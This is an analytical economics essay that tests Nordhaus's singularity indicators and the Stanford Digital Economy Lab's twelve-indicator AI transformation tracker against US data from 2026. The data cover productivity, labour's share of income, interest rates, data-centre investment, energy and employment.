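The tests come from the simulated economy described earlier, in which capital gets 10% more productive every year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. The table gives the results from Nordhaus's 2017 draft, where information capital includes research and development (R&D) as well as computers and software.

| Test | Why the theory predicts it | US data | Result | When growth would pass 20% a year |
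|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Otherwise a lack of workers limits growth | Non-farm business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | No date |
| Productivity growth speeds up | The fastest-improving input gains weight | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Negative | No date |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines take over work from people | National accounts, 1948–2015 | Positive | Around 2100 |
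| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Information capital multiplies | Private capital adjusted for quality, since 1960 | Negative | No date |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Firms buy more of what improves fastest | Private fixed assets, trend for 1960–2012 | Positive | More than a century away |
| Productivity speeds up outside the IT industries | This would reveal IT progress that statistics miss | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | Negative | No date |

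The elasticity should be the most important test, since the model's other predictions depend on it, but the data provide little evidence of its value. Nordhaus estimates it from how capital's share of income changed as capital per worker grew, and gets 1.08 for the whole period and 1.19 for the years since 1965. The estimates drop to 0.66 and 0.83 if he allows for a steady drift in technology that favours one input over the other. The data fit both explanations for a rising capital share: machines could be replacing workers easily, or new technology could be shifting income to capital for some other reason. Even an elasticity below 1 would be compatible with a transition in the task models.

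Productivity growth is a clearer indicator. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. This rules out a transition that was already well advanced, but not one in its first decade, because several of the earlier examples show almost no acceleration that early.

The last test in the table addresses the complaint that official statistics miss much of what computers do. If statisticians underestimate how fast airlines' computers are improving, for example, airlines will seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity will rise unusually fast. Nordhaus looked for this pattern across industries, and only computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 8% a year.

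This leaves the technology that consumers buy directly, which he puts at about 2.5% of GDP. Understating its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would lower the national figure by 0.25 points (2.5% of 10), a quarter of the productivity growth he reports for 2000 to 2014. He mistakenly calculates the effect as 0.025 points. His conclusion still holds, because an understatement of 0.25 points could not hide growth anywhere near 20%.

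Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods that get cheaper fastest. Across 89 categories since 1929, spending shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The published article reaches the same overall result. Its introduction, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the conclusion that a singularity is not near "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of early warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the article puts growth of 20% a year at least a century away. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the published tests also include a rapid fall in capital goods prices and faster wage growth, and the data support neither.

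The wage test fits Nordhaus's model, but it is less useful for judging whether the transition has begun, because models disagree about wages. Wages rise rapidly along with output in his simulation but collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. The price of capital goods is more useful, because it falls steadily if machines start to build machines while people still produce most consumer goods.

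### From a capital share to a date

Nordhaus dates the singularity to the year in which growth passes 20%. In his simulation, this happens at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, so he projects when the actual share will reach that level. It was roughly 40% in the mid-2010s and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace, the remaining 40 points would take about 85 years, so the share would reach 80% in about 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the period he uses to fit the trend. Over the whole period since 1990, the rise has been closer to 0.2 points a year, and at that pace it would take 200 years.

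The link between 80% and 20% comes from the growth equation in his model:

growth of output = α · (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) · growth of L

As before, α is capital's share of income and A is how productive each unit of capital is. With α at 0.8 and a constant workforce, output grows by 20% if A and the capital stock, K, together grow by 25%. In the simulation, A contributes 10 of those 25 percentage points and new machines contribute the other 15.

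Other combinations give very different results. If A grew by 2% and K by 5%, output would grow by 5.6% with capital earning 80% of income. If the growth rates of A and K summed to 40%, output would grow by 20% with capital earning half of income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% when capital earns 55%. The 80% threshold is therefore specific to one simulation, and an economy could pass 20% growth long before capital's share reaches that level.

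Nordhaus applies the same threshold to information capital's share of the capital stock. This is harder to justify because his simulated economy has no other kind of capital, whereas a real automated economy would also need robots, buildings and power stations, which could easily make up more than a fifth of its capital. A commenter on the forum post also rejects this part of the model, but doubts that it affects the overall conclusion, and objects that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model.

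The larger problem is that extrapolation assumes the future will resemble the years used to fit the trend. Farboodi and colleagues note that Nordhaus takes capital's rate of improvement as given, so his model has no feedback from automation to faster improvement. Nearly all the change in the extreme scenario comes after 2027, and a straight line through earlier data would miss it. Nordhaus's dates are best read as evidence that the trends up to about 2015 were too slow to produce a singularity this century on their own.

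### Whether capital should rise or fall relative to output

Nordhaus expects the ratio of capital to output to rise ever faster, while the Stanford lab expects it to fall eventually. They disagree because they count capital differently. Nordhaus uses efficiency units, so a machine that becomes twice as productive counts as two machines. The lab still counts it as one machine, so the improvement shows up as more output per unit of capital.

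The earlier example based on Nordhaus's simulation shows both ratios. Capital starts out worth two years of output, and people save 20% of their income.

| Year | Capital relative to output, counting machines | Capital relative to output, in efficiency units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 29 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 130 |

Both predictions are therefore right about the same economy. In Nordhaus's own formula for the final stage, output per machine rises without limit, as the lab expects. Even his ratio grows more slowly in percentage terms over time, from 10% a year at the start to about 6% in year 50, and it stops rising once capital earns all income.

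The capital-output ratio is hard to interpret in the early years even if everyone agrees on how to measure it. In an economy with steady growth and stable prices for capital goods, it equals the saving rate divided by the sum of growth and depreciation. With 20% saving, 2% growth and 5% depreciation, capital is worth 2.9 years of output. If people raise their saving to 30% to build data centres and growth stays the same, the ratio rises to 4.3. If growth then rises to 15%, the ratio falls to 1.5, passing 3.0 when growth is 5%. A ratio of about 3 could therefore mean either that nothing has happened or that the transition is well under way.

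The lab was therefore right to drop the ratio, because each indicator on its list needs a clear direction. Nordhaus's negative result is still some evidence, because official figures for real capital adjust for quality and so come closer to his definition. By that measure, total capital has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960. Information capital has risen relative to output, but it was too small to reverse the overall decline.

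### The twelve indicators in the Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It divides the last into three series, which track computers and other information-processing equipment as a share of all business equipment, software as a share of the combined stock of software and R&D, and software and R&D together as a share of all business fixed assets.

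Besides the capital-output ratio, the lab dropped the elasticity of substitution, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. Nordhaus's results support that decision, since his estimates fall above or below 1 depending on whether he includes a trend. The lab also left out productivity that official accounts miss, because nobody publishes regular estimates of it, but plans to add a measure from its own GDP-B project.

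Seven series are new:

- growth of output
- growth of labour productivity
- the ten-year real interest rate
- the network-adjusted capital share of electronics manufacturing
- the highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry
- growth of primary energy consumption
- growth of electricity generation

The lab included energy because it expects a rapidly growing stock of machines to use a lot of it, even if computers keep getting more efficient.

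Some of these choices make the tracker less sensitive than it could be. A 20- or 30-year yield would reflect expectations of a more distant boom that the ten-year yield misses. The R&D stock also includes research on drugs and aircraft, so it can grow for reasons unrelated to automation. And the tracker has no series for the price of machines relative to consumer goods.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has also changed its definition of what it is looking for. In June, it called the page a "Takeoff Tracker" and defined takeoff as explosive growth driven by AI. By July it was tracking "transformation", which it defines by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. It kept the same twelve series and statistical rule. An economy growing by 6% a year might meet the newer definition but not the older one, so a reader needs to know whether a rating is evidence of takeoff or of transformation.

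### Capital income along the supply chain

A factory with few workers may still depend on a lot of labour, because people made its machines. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this by tracing each dollar of a product's price back through its suppliers until all of it is counted as capital income or wages.

Take an economy with two industries. Of every dollar spent on chips, 30 cents goes directly to the owners of chip companies, 30 cents to their workers and 40 cents to suppliers of machines. Of every dollar spent on machines, 20 cents goes to owners, 60 cents to workers and 20 cents to suppliers of chips. If c and m are the adjusted capital shares of chips and machines, then

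c = 0.30 + 0.40m

m = 0.20 + 0.20c

Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = 0.38 + 0.08c, so the adjusted shares are 41% (0.38/0.92) for chips and 28% for machines. Capital would seem to earn half if we counted only income inside the chip industry, where owners and workers get 30 cents each. The adjusted share for chips is lower because building the machines takes so much labour.

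If chip factories replaced all their workers and the 30 cents they used to pay in wages went to capital, the adjusted share of chips would rise to only 74%, because people would still earn wages building the machines. The share reaches 100% only when nobody earns wages anywhere in the supply chain, so the lab treats 100% as a sign of a fully self-replicating loop. This makes the measure a much stricter test than capital's share of national income.

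The adjusted capital share measures income, so it can rise without any change in who does the work. If a shortage let chip companies raise the price of a chip from $100 to $150 while their costs stayed the same, direct capital income would rise from $30 to $80. The adjusted share would rise from 41% to about 62% even if every worker stayed in the same job. The calculation also needs an assumption about foreign suppliers, because American electronics makers buy many components abroad and US accounts do not show how those suppliers divide their income between owners and workers.

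The highest adjusted share in any industry needs even more careful interpretation. Renting out buildings takes little labour, so that industry could have the highest share even if machines are not building other machines. The electronics series is more closely connected to the theory.

### How the lab rates an indicator

The lab wants one rule for every series. It first converts each share x into its logit, the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and leaves growth rates as they are. On this scale, a rise from 40% to 50% counts about as much as one from 90% to 93%. The conversion also suits the theory because, with a constant elasticity, steady growth of effective capital per unit of effective labour changes the logit at a constant rate.

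The lab then fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It uses an autoregressive model, which allows deviations from the trend to persist, because one year of weak growth often follows another.

With so few years of data, the fitted trend could be wrong. To account for this, the lab uses the model to generate many artificial histories and fits a new trend to each one. It then takes each trend's value for 2010 and simulates how the series might fluctuate around that value after 2019. The trend's values after 2010 therefore don't affect the simulations, even though the lab used data up to 2019 to estimate the trend.

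Finally, the lab compares the average of the past year's actual data with the same average in the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and the 80th is neutral.

Holding the trend flat has large consequences. For example, a share might have risen by half a percentage point a year from 1997 to 2019, with a fitted value of 36% in 2010 and a typical deviation of one point. If we ignore uncertainty about the trend, the cut-off for strong evidence is 37.6%, which the series would have passed by 2014. The table shows the result the rule would give in 2026 if the lab held the trend flat and if it extended the trend beyond 2019.

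| After 2019, the share | Value in 2026 | Rating with the trend held flat | Rating with the trend extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops rising | 40.5% | Strong | Contradictory |
| Rises at the old pace | 44% | Strong | Neutral |
| Rises twice as fast | 47.5% | Strong | Strong |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rates capital's share of income as strong evidence because it has been rising for a long time. The lab's rule gives the same rating in all three cases, including the one in which the rise ended before ChatGPT existed.

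The lab made this choice because it wants the persistence of an old trend to count. There is a reasonable argument for that. In the slow example with an elasticity of 1.25, the main early sign is a steady rise in capital's share, which a rule that extended the old trend would classify as normal until capital earned nearly everything. But a steady rise could also result from growing market power or a change in the mix of industries.

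The rule is strict for a series that was falling before 2019. If the share in the example had instead fallen by half a point a year, it would have been 31.5% in 2019 and would have to rise back above 36.8% to count even as mild evidence. A sudden rise of four points would leave the rating at neutral, even though it would be remarkable after two decades of decline. This matters in practice because the share of information-processing equipment fell from 2000 to 2015.

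Publishing both ratings would solve most of the problem. The flat version shows whether an indicator is high compared with 2010, and the extended version shows whether its path has changed since 2019.

### How often chance would trigger the thresholds

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile. On average, 2.4 of the twelve indicators would reach it, and another 2.4 would count as contradictory. There is a 46% chance that at least one would reach the 95th percentile, so a single strong rating is weak evidence of change.

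In May 2026 the lab counted five indicators that had reached the 80th percentile. If the twelve indicators were independent, five or more would do so about 7% of the time. But output, labour productivity and total factor productivity tend to rise and fall together, and so do the two energy series. The twelve can be sorted into five groups: three measures of growth, three capital shares, three measures of information capital, two energy series, and the interest rate. If the indicators within each group always moved together, an average of 2.4 would still reach the 80th percentile, but the chance of five or more would rise to 18%. Any indicator with a long-standing upward trend raises that chance further.

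The thresholds also miss real changes. If annual growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points around its average, it must be about 1.3 points above that average to count as mild evidence and 2.5 points above to count as strong evidence. In the example with an elasticity of 1.25, growth is only 1.2 points higher after ten years. That growth would have slightly less than an even chance of counting as mild evidence, even though the economy is on its way to growing more than 20% a year. Capital's share rises by seven points over the same decade and would easily count as evidence.

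The growth indicators respond slowly but are fairly convincing once they do, while the share indicators respond early but also to many other things. Adding up ratings treats the two kinds as equal. It would be better to ask how much more likely each reading is in a transition than in a normal economy. For example, a normal economy has a 15% chance of a mild rating. If a transition raised that chance to 30%, the rating would double the odds that one was under way. If an old trend made the rating nearly certain with or without a transition, it would barely change the odds.

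### Telling automation from an investment boom

Companies might build data centres because they expect to sell AI services, while people still do nearly all the work. Many of the tracker's indicators would rise in that case too.

| Indicator | Ordinary AI investment boom | Start of full automation | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output and labour productivity | Rises for a few years | Keeps rising | Only after several years |
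| Growth of total factor productivity | Changes little | Usually rises | Yes, if it rises and stays high |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Rises with borrowing | Rises or stays low | No |
| Capital's share of income | Rises or falls | Usually rises | Only together with capital per worker |
| Network-adjusted capital shares | Rise if profit margins widen | Rise towards 100% | Yes, after allowing for margins |
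| The three shares of information capital | Rise | Rise | No |
| Energy use and electricity generation | Rise | Rise | No |

Total factor productivity separates an investment boom from growth due to better technology because it leaves out growth that comes from having more machines. A boom that doubles the number of data centres raises output, but economists attribute that gain to capital. For the same reason, flat total factor productivity does not rule out automation. If machines could do every job and build more machines without getting any better, output could grow by 5 or 15% a year with no rise in total factor productivity.

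Capital's share of income is more informative when combined with capital per worker. A boom gives each worker more capital, which by itself lowers capital's share if capital and labour are gross complements. A share that keeps rising as capital per worker grows is therefore better evidence of substitution than a rising share alone. Market power could produce the same combination, so it would help to check whether profit margins are also growing.

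Hours of work could provide a check that is not distorted when chip companies raise their prices and profit margins. A boom in data centres needs more electricians, engineers and factory workers, so total hours along the supply chain should grow roughly in line with the amount of equipment. If machines were starting to build machines, the amount of equipment would grow much faster than the hours. Statisticians would have to add up the hours across suppliers, including foreign ones, and adjust the amount of equipment for quality, which would take a lot of work.

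## Applying the indicators to the United States in 2026

On July 1, 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated its twelve indicators as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
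| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; both network-adjusted capital shares; primary energy consumption |
| Contradictory | None |

Six of the twelve indicators had reached the 80th percentile, up from five in May. If nothing had changed since 2010, six or more would get that high by chance about 2% of the time, assuming the indicators are independent. That figure rises to about 12% if the indicators within each of the five groups always move together. So something has probably changed, but all six could also rise in an ordinary investment boom. In addition, both indicators rated strong have a long upward trend, which the lab's rule treats as evidence in itself.

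Total factor productivity and the network-adjusted capital shares are better at distinguishing automation from a boom, and neither was unusual. In electronics manufacturing, the adjusted capital share was flat or falling slightly. It should rise towards 100% as machines take over the work of building machines.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and that AI use is spreading fast, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. AI's effects on jobs and aggregate productivity appear small so far. They finished most of the analysis in June, so the official figures for the second half of 2026 are a useful check on both assessments.

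### Output growth

U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth has averaged a little over 2% a year since 2000, so several years at 4.3% would be remarkable.

One quarter of fast growth is not enough to show that the transition has started, because quarterly growth varies widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives rates of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

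The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the output of nonfarm businesses 2.6% higher than a year earlier. Output has grown by an average of 2.7% a year since the end of 2019, so growth has not accelerated.

The third quarter's strong growth has an ordinary explanation. Investment, consumer spending and government spending all rose. Brown links data centres, software and consumers to the upward revision from 3.4%. Spending by American consumers and firms, excluding inventories, grew faster than GDP, at 5.8%. Imports also rose, so part of this spending went to foreign producers.

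AI servers are a large part of this. Net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes these servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to figures from the economist Joseph Politano cited in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. An imported server adds the same amount to investment and to imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP, so buying it leaves GDP unchanged. It can raise GDP later, once somebody uses it to produce something.

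Growth of 2.6% fits most of the slower paths in the models. It can't distinguish between Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, because these diverge mainly after 2027.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Hours worked did not grow, so the whole increase in business output came from higher productivity. At first glance, these figures look like the start of a transition.

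The longer comparisons are much less dramatic.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown clearly faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s, and after nearly seven years, output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But growth since 2019 is close to the long-run average and below the nearly 3% a year that the United States reached around 2000, when computers and the internet were spreading through businesses. Growth in the last year was also similar to growth in the previous six, although far more people were using AI by then.

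Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. The third-quarter figures, released after they wrote, do not weaken that argument much.

They expect AI to bring large and lasting productivity gains, with most of the transition still to come. They think it has the three marks of a general purpose technology, one that raises productivity for many years: people use it widely, it leads to related inventions, and it keeps improving.

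Limited use could explain why the effect on productivity is not yet visible. Korinek and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of its size. If AI can help with 10% of labour's tasks, people use it for those tasks 20% of the time, and it saves about 36% of the cost each time, total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

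Total factor productivity showed no break from recent levels in the July tracker. It can stay flat while labour productivity speeds up, because labour productivity also rises when each worker has more equipment. Suppose capital earns 45% of income and capital per hour grows by 2% a year. If labour productivity rises by 2.3%, more capital contributes 0.9 points and everything else contributes 1.4. If a building boom raised the growth of capital per hour to 3%, labour productivity would grow by about 2.8% with no faster improvement in technology. The first effect of the data centres could therefore look like a modest productivity revival.

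Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations, however, rose by 5.0% over the year, twice as fast as in nonfarm business as a whole. These corporations produce roughly two thirds of nonfarm business output. If both numbers were right, productivity in the remaining third, mostly finance and unincorporated firms, would have had to fall by nearly 3%. A mismatch between data sources seems more likely than a fall of that size. But if the gap persists after the next annual revisions, it will deserve more attention than the headline quarterly figure.

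### Labour's share of income

Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Economists measure this share in several ways, so the figure is not directly comparable with Autor and Kausik's 58.4% for 2019.

Labour's share of income was already falling decades ago. In Autor and Kausik's data, it fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1987 and 2019. Nordhaus found that capital's share rose by about half a percentage point a year from 2000 to the mid-2010s.

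Labour's share seems to have fallen faster in the latest year. Its growth rate is roughly the growth of hourly pay, minus productivity growth, minus the rise in the prices businesses charge. Hourly compensation rose by 4.2% over the year and productivity by 2.4%. If business prices rose as fast as consumer prices, at about 3.5%, the share fell by 1.7%, or 0.9 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 0.7 points a year in the slow transition with an elasticity of 1.25.

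Roytburg reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the falling share to a decade of older automation, tighter control of hiring after the pandemic and capital spending, not to AI. Daco argues that AI has so far only concentrated profits in fewer firms.

The timing supports him on the level of the share. Most of the decline happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that labour's share had fallen in most countries since about 1980, and attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper investment goods.

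But this is a weaker objection to the growth models than to the claim that chatbots lowered the share. Full automation would continue older automation, and cheap machines replacing workers is the mechanism in those models. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 1.25, the same value as in Nordhaus's simulation. So an old decline could be an early part of a long transition, although most other estimates of the elasticity are lower.

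Profits are a more serious rival explanation. Corporate profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter, according to Roytburg. Profits rose at annual rates of $384 billion in that quarter and $206 billion in the next, together nearly 2% of GDP. Machines could hardly have taken over enough work in six months to cause that increase, especially since total hours worked barely changed.

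Higher prices could have caused the fall in labour's share. Oil pushed up inflation in the spring and summer, and wages usually take time to catch up. If firms' prices rise 1% more than their labour costs per unit of output, labour's share immediately falls by about half a point, even if everyone keeps the same job. In nonfinancial corporations, profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the year while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%.

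The kind of capital that firms own also affects labour's share, because the official measure counts the replacement of worn-out capital as part of output. If a company swaps $100 of buildings that lose 3% of their value a year for $100 of chips that lose 25%, it needs another $22 of income a year to cover the extra depreciation. A shift towards computers therefore lowers labour's share without making the owners of capital any richer.

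Most of the models predict a falling labor share, but the decline would be better evidence if it continued after profit margins stopped widening. Daco doesn't see 50% as a floor, and nothing in the growth models makes it one either.

### Real interest rates

The ten-year real yield was high enough in July for a mild rating, but not clearly outside its historical range. It was high compared with the 2010s, but not compared with early 2000, when ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds yielded about 4%. Their yield fell below zero in the early 2010s and again during the pandemic, then rose as the Federal Reserve fought inflation.

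In the earlier example, a 20% chance that growth would jump to 10% after ten years raised the 20-year yield by only 0.6 percentage points. A change of that size could easily be part of the recent rise, but other causes are at least as plausible. The Federal Reserve's preferred measure of consumer prices was 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, and Brown expects the strong economy to give the Fed more room to raise rates. The government also has about $40 trillion of debt to finance.

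AI may be raising yields even if nobody expects explosive growth. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other components. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Together, these increases were large enough to raise the overall inflation rate. Higher inflation can lead to tighter monetary policy, which would add to the upward pressure on yields from companies' borrowing for data centres.

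### Information capital and data centres

All three measures of information capital have risen. Software and R&D have made up a growing share of business assets for decades. Software's share of combined software and R&D assets has recovered since the pandemic, and information-processing equipment's share of all equipment has returned to a level last seen in the early 2000s.

The comparison with the earlier peak is a reason for caution. That peak in the share of computers came at the end of the dot-com boom and was followed by a bust rather than a transition. The equipment share then fell for 15 years.

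The three shares also depend on prices, because the lab values each kind of capital at its current replacement cost. If computers make up 20% of equipment and their prices rise by 10% while other prices stay the same, their share rises to 21.6% even if the amount of equipment doesn't change. Memory chips and software are getting more expensive, so higher prices probably explain some of the recent rise.

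Some of the most important inputs to data centres have recently become more expensive, whereas capital goods should become steadily cheaper if machines are building machines. The rise may be temporary, because chip factories take years to build, and a transition could also begin with shortages. But it suggests that the supply of machines is still limited by things that more machines cannot quickly provide.

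The data on hours worked in manufacturing are similar. Output of durable goods, which include computers and machinery, was 3.3% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while hours rose by 1.9%. Productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 0.1% over the year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. If factories were starting to run without people, output should be growing much faster than hours. The American figures are not conclusive, though, because so many of the servers are imported.

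The AI investment boom is large by ordinary standards but small compared with the investment in the fast-growth models. Net imports of large computers equal about 1.4% of American GDP. Total AI investment is higher because it also includes buildings, power equipment and software. Even at five times the import figure, it would take more than 25 years to build the extra capital that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario requires by 2030. Much of today's investment also replaces chips that wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

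### The fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell steeply in the autumn of 2026. The main index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

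The fall shows that investors now put a lower value on these companies' future profits, but it is much weaker evidence about whether machines will take over most work.

If a company's profits grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, its shares are worth next year's profit divided by r − g. With r at 7% and g at 4%, they are worth 33 times that profit. If r rises to 8%, they are worth 25 times, a fall of a quarter. The whole decline in chip stocks could therefore come from a rise of one percentage point in the required return, with no change in anyone's view of AI. Expectations of faster economic growth could even raise the required return, although the worries Reuters describes make that explanation unlikely here.

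AI companies' profits and automation can also move in opposite directions. If competition makes AI services very cheap, these companies earn less and other firms automate more.

A long slump in share prices would still matter, because companies that can't raise money build fewer data centres, and in nearly all the models the pace of the transition depends partly on investment. The third-quarter investment figures mostly predate the fall in share prices. Any effect would show up first in chip orders and new data-centre construction in early 2027.

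The dot-com crash is a useful precedent. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and investment in computers slumped. Productivity still grew quickly until about 2004, as firms learned to use what they had already bought.

### Electricity and energy

In July the tracker showed electricity generation growing slightly faster and nothing unusual in total energy use. Even slightly faster growth is a change, since American electricity generation hardly grew between the late 2000s and the early 2020s.

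A growing stock of machines should need more power, but the early effect on total demand would be modest. If data centres use 5% of the country's electricity and their consumption grows by 20% a year, they add one percentage point to the growth of total demand in the first year. After ten years at that pace, they would use 31% as much electricity as the whole country does today.

In a fully automated economy, the increase would be much larger. If the stock of machines grew by 15% a year and each machine used 5% less energy every year, their total energy use would still grow by about 9% a year, and the tracker shows no growth close to that rate.

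Electric cars, new factories and hot summers also raise electricity use. But slow growth in generation is weak evidence against a transition, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. If data centres were waiting for power, demand could be rising much faster than generation. Electricity prices and the length of the queue for grid connections would then be more informative than generation.

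### Employment and wages

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the government also took 78,000 jobs off its estimates for September and October. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier.

The shrinking labour force explains the combination. It lost about a million people over the year, and the number of unemployed fell by 0.9 million, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed in the household survey. If that million had stayed in the labour force without finding work, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6%, almost the same as a year before.

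Employers' records look somewhat better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* implies a gain of about 74,000 jobs a month, or 67,000 after later revisions.

In another decade, that would have signalled serious weakness. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady may now be close to zero. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank attributes this to an ageing workforce and to immigration adding fewer workers than it did (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Ageing began to affect employment long before AI. In November, 59.3% of adults had a job, compared with more than 64% in 2000 (Money Tracker Daily, 2026, *Jobs Report*).

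If demand for labour had stayed strong while the number of workers fell, wages should have risen faster. Instead, average hourly earnings grew by only 3.0% over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021, while inflation was nearly 4%, so demand for labour has probably weakened too. The broader measure of compensation, which includes benefits, was still rising slightly faster than consumer prices in the third quarter, so pay is under less pressure than hourly earnings alone suggest.

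AI could be one cause of weaker demand, but the job losses in November are not good evidence of it. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, and language models can do little of the work in either. Manufacturing and construction, which supply data centres, both grew. Insurance, which involves a lot of office work, is the most suggestive exception, because its employment has fallen for 13 months in a row.

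None of this is anywhere near the unemployment that the extreme scenario reaches by 2030. It is compatible with the modest scenario.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals could hide an effect on a small group. Carollo and colleagues see some evidence that AI has affected early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used records from a large payroll company. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar decline. The study compares jobs within the same firms, so the decline among young workers does not simply reflect trouble at technology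 companies.

This is closer to a direct sign of substitution than anything in the national accounts. Beginners do many of the routine, well-documented tasks that language models can take over, while experienced workers rely more on unwritten knowledge.

A 13% fall in the affected group's employment would still be nearly invisible in the totals. If the group makes up 2% of all workers, the fall would reduce total employment by about 0.3%. If none of the people who lost or missed out on those jobs found other work or left the labour force, the unemployment rate would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

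The gap may have other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and higher interest rates hit the same firms just as ChatGPT came out. Comparing jobs within firms removes much of this problem but not all, because a company that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners rather than dismiss experienced staff. A similar gap in occupations and countries that had no pandemic hiring boom would considerably strengthen the case that AI is the cause.

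### Evidence from other countries

Labour's share of income fell worldwide before 2014. This suggests that the American decline has causes that are not specific to the United States, and it makes AI unlikely to have caused most of the decline.

Hardware exporters are the most revealing comparison for the investment boom. Imported servers add nothing to American GDP on arrival, but they add to the GDP of the places that make them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, grew by more than 7% in 2025, far above its usual rate. Foreign demand for its exports drove that growth, even though it was as fast as people expect from an economic transformation.

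### Readings and verdicts

| Indicator | Latest reading | What the models predict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | GDP up 4.3% at an annual rate; business output up 2.6% over the year | Little change at first, then a rise | No acceleration over a full year |
| Labour productivity | Up 2.4% over the year, against 2.3% a year since 2019 | Rises | Better than the 2010s, but the pickup predates generative AI |
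| Total factor productivity | No break from recent levels (July) | Usually rises | No sign of a transition |
| Labour's share of income | 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 | Usually falls | Right direction, but an old trend and wide profit margins could explain it |
| Network-adjusted capital shares | Flat or slightly lower in electronics (July) | Rise towards 100% | No sign of self-replicating machines |
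| Real interest rates | Elevated, within the historical range (July) | Rise or stay low | Cannot separate AI from inflation and borrowing |
| Information capital | Equipment share back to its level of the early 2000s (July) | Rises | Clear investment boom, partly due to higher prices |
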